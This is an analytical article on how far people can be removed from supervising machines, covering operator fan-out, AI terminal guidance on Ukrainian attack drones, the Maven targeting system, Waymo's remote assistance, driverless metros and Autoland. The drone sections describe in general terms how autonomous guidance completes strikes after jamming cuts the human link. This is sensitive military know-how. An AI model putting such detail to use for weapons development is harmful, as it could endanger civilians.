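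At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a leader of the Air Force's procurement office, warned that the service could "risk drowning people in the data" once it connects all the sensors. He wants pilots to have a fairly simple set of decisions. His warning is an expert's judgement, and the Air Force has not published a measured limit on how many machines one person can supervise. In the simulator study by Lyons's group, pilots had to put in extra mental effort when one drone was unreliable, so the limit will probably depend on how reliable the worst drone is.

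### Demonstrations and daily operations

The highest numbers come from short trials with extra staff.

| Trial or operation | Machines | Who directed them | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator test, 2005 | 4 | One pilot | A sensor operator for each aircraft |
| OFFSET, Adams and colleagues, 2021 | 103 in one shift | One commander | Some simulated, with spotters and battery crews on site |
| OFFSET, Taranta and colleagues, 2021 | 174 | One operator | A separate commander, health engineer and field crew |
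| Reaper demonstration, 2023 | 3 | One crew | About 30 minutes |
| Valkyrie test, 2025 | 2 | One fighter pilot | Training scenario |
| YFQ-44A test, 2026 | 1 | One fighter pilot | First demonstration from an F-22 |
| Usual drone operations | 1 | One crew | Shifts around the clock |

The table shows no steady trend because the machines and tasks differ so much. A small robot that checks printed tags needs far less from its operator than a Reaper that may have to fire a missile near friendly troops.

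A trial can show that the controls work and that a person can cope for a while. To decide how many operators it needs, an armed force also has to know what happens on the worst days. It could have ordinary crews supervise several aircraft for weeks, introduce failures that affect all of them, and record how long each aircraft waits for help. The consequences of a wait matter as much as its length, since ten minutes may be harmless on a transit flight but fatal over a battle.

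The trial should also count everyone the operator relies on. If one operator controls four drones but needs two engineers and a second pilot on call, four people are supporting four drones, and reporting a ratio of four drones to one person would be misleading.

### What changes the number

The basic example shows how much each factor can matter. All the figures below are invented, and they assume identical machines that never need attention at the same time.

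| Situation | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Runs for 9 minutes, needs 1 minute | 9 ÷ 1 + 1 | 10 |
| Runs for 18 minutes before it needs attention | 18 ÷ 1 + 1 | 19 |
| One 1-minute order serves ten machines | 9 ÷ 0.1 + 1 | 91 |
| The same, but one machine in ten also needs its own minute | 9 ÷ 0.2 + 1 | 46 |
| The operator takes a minute to notice each problem | 9 ÷ 2 + 1 | 5.5 |
| A weapon decision adds 2 minutes to each interaction | 9 ÷ 3 + 1 | 4 |

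Machines can run unattended for longer only if their routine work is automated. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators could supervise only a few drones without automatic route planning and obstacle avoidance. Automating these functions also spares operators many small, frequent interruptions.

Orders to groups have the largest effect, as in both OFFSET systems. Their benefit shrinks quickly when individual machines get stuck, because the operator has to deal with each one separately. In the table, a problem with one machine in ten halves the fan-out. When a task requires close coordination, the work can also grow faster than the number of robots. For example, if two robots push the corners of a heavy box, an operator who steers them separately has to keep switching between them to hold it straight.

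Shared alerts can shorten the time before the operator notices a problem, which was the largest delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. If the operator in the example notices each problem in 30 seconds instead of a minute, the fan-out rises from 5.5 to 7. When a jammed signal affects ten drones, a single alert that identifies the cause and lists all ten is also easier to act on than ten separate alarms. But the alert has to be reliable, or the operator will spend the saved time checking it.

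Poor communication links reduce fan-out by making each interaction longer and leaving the operator unsure what the machines are doing. Designers can respond by letting the machines carry on alone. *GURU* describes trials for DARPA's CODE programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some flights took place without communications or GPS. While the link is down, though, the person is out of the loop, so the aircraft may do only what somebody was willing to authorise in advance.

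The simple formula is less useful when machines do different tasks, but we can still add up the share of the operator's time each one takes. A scout drone that runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention takes 10% of the operator's time. An armed drone that runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 takes 25%. Five scouts and two armed drones would therefore take all of it. The real limit is lower because the operator needs time to remember the details of one task after working on another. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this switching time from the rest of the interaction, so their results don't provide a standard allowance for it.

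Weapon decisions limit fan-out most when a person has to approve each shot. An operator with 100 machines can give each one an average of 36 seconds an hour. If checking a target properly takes 20 seconds and all 100 machines find targets at once, the last machine will wait 33 minutes. A commander who wants such a swarm to attack quickly must either authorise shots in advance by area or type of target, or bring in many more people to check targets. If most of the swarm only searches and a few machines carry weapons, one person may still have time to check each shot.

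## Where has removing people paid off?

Removing people from the controls has brought benefits in driverless metros, in Waymo's taxis and in the last seconds of many drone attacks in Ukraine. Some light aircraft can land themselves if the pilot collapses. The US Army has reported needing far fewer staff to choose targets, although the comparison behind that claim is weak. In most of these cases, some of the work moved to other people, but the gains were often still large.

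### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are "first-person view" (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. They are hardest to control near the target. Portable jammers cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, and hills or buildings can block the signal. The link can also lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

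In terminal guidance, a computer on the drone flies the final approach. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's study for the think tank CSIS, describes a widely used system called VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can fix the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies on through the jammed zone. Once the target is in view, the pilot confirms it and locks on, and the drone flies itself into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly, for example towards a tank's thinnest armour.

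A similar module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, costs $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target, another controls the flight, and a neural network continually updates the target's outline as it moves.

The drone flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres by itself, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, which takes about 4 to 36 seconds at 100 km/h. The pilot is in the loop for the choice of target, because the drone can't attack until the pilot selects one. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot is out of the loop for the rest of the flight and can't call the drone off if a civilian walks into its path.

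### Hit rates, crews and the rival cable

Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. They also said a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The figures are consistent, since a hit takes about eight drones on average if 12% of them hit (1 ÷ 0.12) and 1.3 if 75% do.

The figures come from interviews, though several organisations agreed on them. They don't come from a controlled trial in which pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance, so some of the difference could come from units saving their guided drones for favourable conditions. The best pilots would also gain less, because they already hit 30–50% of the time by hand, and guidance would roughly double their success instead of quadrupling it. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told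 the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80%, but he called the results preliminary and he sells the product.

Terminal guidance saves labor by raising the hit rate, while the crew stays the same size. An FPV team commonly has a pilot, someone who prepares the drones and explosives, and often a third person who navigates or watches through another drone. If three people spend half an hour on each attempt, each hit takes 12.5 person-hours at a 12% hit rate and two at a 75% hit rate. The same crew can then make about six times as many hits in the same time, which matters to an army with too few soldiers.

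The pilot's job also becomes easier to learn. Soldiers can master the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. The pilot still finds and chooses the target but no longer needs the skill to hit it.

Many other people support each attack. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people in Ukraine, use "the crew" to mean the soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools behind the drones. Long-range attacks need even more preparation. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that analysts he doesn't know send him a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission.

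Operators' opinions of AI targeting vary. One operator, whose unit had tested it, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. VGI-9's makers say their product can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. Both accounts could be accurate, since products differ and a vehicle on a smooth road is easier to track.

A drone can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI targeting. But a cable limits range and can snag, so it doesn't suit every attack.

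Terminal guidance has nonetheless spread. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's production. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million (Breaking Defense (2025)). Ukraine has not published a count showing whether it got them, but the Kyiv Independent describes the function as fairly standard on FPV drones. In August 2026, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reported that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can complete an attack after losing the link.

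Russia has also made its drones less dependent on radio signals. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that some Geran drones navigate using stored images of the terrain. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, a Ukrainian defence adviser says that jamming over Kyiv stops drones that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still get through.

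### Did 20 people replace 2,000?

The most striking claim that a military has saved staff concerns the Maven Smart System, the software that US forces later used to plan strikes on Iran. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through exercises in which staff found and ranked targets, then assigned them to units that fired live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the study, the earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, which would make the saving about 99%.

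The larger number, 2,000, is doubtful. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the time, describes the cell as a "25-person team". The cell belonged to an air operations centre that had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003). The larger number therefore seems to describe the whole centre, which also handled refuelling, airspace, rescues and most of the 41,404 sorties that allied aircraft flew in 30 days. Only 842 missions in that period, about 28 a day, were against urgent or moving targets.

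A team of 20 is only 20% smaller than a cell of 25. This probably understates the saving, because the 25 could call on hundreds of analysts and planners in the same building, and Maven may have done some of the work of those analysts and planners. The true saving could be almost anywhere between 20% and 99%. To narrow that range, researchers would have to give both teams the same targets and count everyone who contributed.

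The tasks also differed in risk, since a mistake with a practice target does much less harm than one with a real target. In 2003, the team had to estimate how many civilians a real strike might harm, and could refer the riskiest cases as far up as the defense secretary (Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*).

Maven finds possible targets in images and sends requests through the chain of command, where a person still has to approve each strike. Some work moved to the software's developers. At least 21 companies took part in the project and delivered improvements every 90 days.

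A large saving is still plausible because Maven automates data collection, which took up most of analysts' time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the project, said his staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In a 40-hour week, halving the collection time would free more than 19 hours, while halving the analysis time would free about 36 minutes. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection from someone with a stake in the project, but the Pentagon's AI chief has described the same problem, saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026)).

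The Pentagon seems to have used much of the saved time to choose more targets. CSIS estimates that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war were ten times what was possible before Maven. The number of Maven users also rose, from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to perhaps 80,000 a year later, if Palantir's claim about the growth rate is right. As with drone patrols, total staffing can grow even as the work per target falls. The number of strikes doesn't show how many hit the right target, which is the question in the disputed strike at Minab.

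In the same war, nine US airmen used AI "bots" to rewrite top-secret warnings about Iranian threats at a lower classification and send them to cockpits. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told senators that the task had taken people 20 to 30 minutes and now took two or three seconds (Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). He described the humans as "on the loop", but nobody can check a message in two seconds, so they could only monitor the process as a whole. Conley said the tool had saved many aircraft, but the Air Force has not published the data behind that claim.

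### Taxis without drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis have the best safety record of any system that removes a person from a complex task. The table compares them with human drivers over the same distance.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports, 2024 study | 7.1 million | 80% in crashes with a reported injury, 55% in crashes reported to police |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% in injury claims, 88% in property-damage claims |
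| Waymo's data to June 2026 | 270 million | 82% in crashes with an injury, 95% in crashes with a serious injury or death |

The first row comes from a summary of earlier research in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the second from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and the third from Waymo itself. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

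Waymo's employees took part in all three analyses, but the results are hard to dismiss because the company has to report crashes to the federal regulator and the insurance claims come from other people. Waymo also had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the latest models, so the driver-assistance features in newer cars don't explain the difference.

The comparison applies only to the kinds of roads where Waymo drives, which are urban and already mapped by the company, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out. Deaths are also too rare for a firm estimate. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have only about three in 270 million miles.

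Waymo has removed the driver from its robotaxis, but people still do some of the work. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A car can request advice from an assistant in an unclear situation, but the assistant doesn't steer it. Waymo told Congress that its staff had never driven a car remotely on US roads (Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)). About half the assistants work in the Philippines, while a US team deals with collisions and the police (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

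Staffing 70 remote-assistance posts around the clock takes about 350 people, at five per post. Waymo's cars drove four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, that driving would have taken about 267,000 hours, or the work of some 6,700 full-time drivers. By this estimate, remote assistance takes about 5% of the labour that human driving would have. Each of the 400,000 weekly rides used less than two minutes of an assistant's time on average.

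One assistant can cover dozens of cars partly because a car that needs help can usually stop and wait, which a drone over a battle cannot do. But one event can leave many cars needing help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent so many requests for help at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Robotaxis still need people to do some of the work that taxi drivers do besides driving. Depot workers remove whatever passengers leave behind, as one told Reist (2026) in *Cleaning Up Poop*. Sleeping passengers have prompted emergency calls, and Los Angeles firefighters opened the door of one car to check on its rider (The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026)). A driver would have woken him. The time spent on cleaning and emergency calls reduces the saving from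 removing drivers, but it is unlikely to equal the time of thousands of drivers.

### Trains without drivers

Driverless metros have the longest record. Lille in northern France opened one in 1983, and dozens of cities now have them. Computers drive the trains, work the doors and respond to most faults, while staff in a control room watch the whole line. The train can usually stop if something goes wrong, and fences, tunnels and often platform doors keep people and vehicles off the track, so the computer doesn't have to recognise a child or a cyclist.

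Judith Cohen and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2015 that running trains without staff on board could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. Wage savings are smaller if the remaining staff earn more. Instead of driving, some of them patrol stations and trains, help passengers and walk to trains that have stopped in tunnels. Each can cover several trains.

The saving depends on whether anyone still has to be on board. On two London lines, automating the driving changed the job of the staff member on each train but did not remove the post. Victoria line trains have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but an operator sits in the cab, closes the doors and starts the train. Docklands Light Railway trains have no driver's cab, but an attendant travels on each one.

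Old metro lines can also go driverless. Paris converted Line 1, which opened in 1900, between 2007 and 2012 and kept it running for most of that time. The operator fitted platform doors, ran driverless and driven trains together for about a year, and moved the drivers to other lines or trained them for other work. The guarantee of other work helped the displaced drivers accept the change.

### An aircraft that lands itself in an emergency

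Garmin's Autoland is for small aircraft that often fly with one pilot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on distance, runway length, weather and fuel, then flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A synthetic voice reports what the aircraft is doing to air traffic control, and screens show the passengers what to expect. US regulators first certified it in 2020.

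Its first real emergency was the King Air's landing in Colorado, with two conscious pilots on board. The automatic radio message wrongly announced that the pilot was incapacitated. The error did no harm and probably helped the aircraft get priority, but it misled controllers about what was happening on board.

One successful landing is weak evidence of how often Autoland would fail, so the certification tests are a better guide. Even an imperfect system is valuable, because passengers who can't fly have little chance of landing safely by themselves.

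Autoland doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed. The pilot has the same job as before, and Autoland takes over only if the pilot can't continue or chooses to let it. Airlines might one day use a similar system to argue for flying with a single pilot, but removing the second pilot would require much stronger evidence.

### What do the successes have in common?

The table shows how well five conditions might explain these successes. It also includes the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance and the Reaper's automatic take-off and landing.

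| Case | Narrow function | Bounded environment | Safe fallback | Clear measure of success | Plainly worse alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes, if a cable is impractical |
| Maven | No | No | Staff can reject a target | No | For collecting data |
| Waymo | No | Yes | Usually, by stopping | Yes | No |
| Driverless metros | Yes | Yes | Yes, by stopping | Yes | No |
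| Autoland | Yes | Partly | Only if a pilot is conscious | Yes | Yes, if no pilot is conscious |
| Ground collision avoidance | Yes | Partly | Only if the pilot is conscious | Yes | Yes |
| Reaper take-off and landing | Yes | Yes | Partly, by trying again | Yes | No |

No condition holds in every case. Waymo is the main exception to the need for a narrow function, because city driving involves pedestrians, roadworks and other drivers' mistakes. Terminal guidance is the main exception to the need for a bounded environment. It works in a war where the enemy uses smoke, decoys and camouflage against it, because the pilot has already made the hardest judgement.

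Automation seems to need a safe fallback less when the alternative is plainly worse. Driverless taxis and trains replaced drivers who were already fairly safe, so they needed a safe way to stop when something went wrong. A fighter heading for the ground can't stop, but its pilot is about to die anyway, so a failed automatic rescue makes things no worse. Automated terminal guidance is similar if the drone would otherwise miss, except that a drone that loses its target could hit someone else.

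A clear measure of success is the most common condition among the cases where removing people has paid off, and only Maven plainly lacks one. Developers can use crashes per mile, safe landings and unwanted pull-ups to find what to fix, and these measures also give sceptics a reason to change their minds. The Army measured Maven by how efficiently it handled targets, which can improve even if more of the targets are wrong. This makes Maven's benefits harder to judge than Waymo's, although both have saved people a lot of work.

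A list of successes can't prove that these conditions caused them, because failures may have met the same conditions. The function that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft was very narrow, but it had no safe response to a false reading, and pilots could fly the aircraft without it.

Favourable conditions don't guarantee safety or a staff saving, because the quality of the system matters too. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, drove in mapped cities, could stop its cars and had to report crashes, just like Waymo. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Pulling over was meant to be the safe fallback, but the software had misjudged the collision. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding its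 robotaxis the following year. The New York Times reported that Cruise had employed about 1.5 support workers for every car.

### Does more general AI remove the need for limits?

More general AI may let machines handle a wider range of situations, but the public evidence so far mostly shows developers expanding that range step by step. By summer 2026, anyone could order a Waymo in more than ten cities, and its reduction in injuries was about the same after 270 million miles as after 7.1 million. This is good evidence that a learned system can keep its safety record as it expands, though the latest figures cover only five metropolitan areas. In each new city, Waymo starts with a specialist in the car, then carries only employees, and later opens to the public.

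Insurers face the same question when a company starts running driverless cars in a new area. When data are limited, actuaries use credibility weighting, which gives the company's own record more weight as its relevant experience grows. A million miles driven in sunny Phoenix would therefore count for less in a city with snow.

Cheap drones are also limited by the size of their onboard computers. The most capable models run in data centres, but a drone most needs to act alone when jamming has cut its connection to them. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software on Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that machine learning was easiest to put on drones for specific, predictable tasks such as terminal guidance. AI has improved greatly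 since those assessments, and small computers may now run much better software. To show that drones can choose their own targets, developers would still need to publish how often the drones attack the wrong people.

A Ukrainian test indicates what wider autonomy might look like. A reconnaissance drone photographed a car from several angles and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car by itself. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. The operators could wait because it was flying over a training field, but a drone lost for 20 minutes over a town could be dangerous even if it eventually found the right car.

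General models have changed military office work faster than they have changed weapons. An official quoted by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Pentagon staff used 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text these models process) a day during the war with Iran, but neither speed nor usage measures accuracy.

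The nine airmen's tool may be the best clue to how general AI will change automation in the near term. They began building it on the first day of the war, after realising their aircraft were in danger. General AI tools let a small team automate a new task quickly, but the task was still a narrow one of removing secrets from a warning and sending it to a cockpit.
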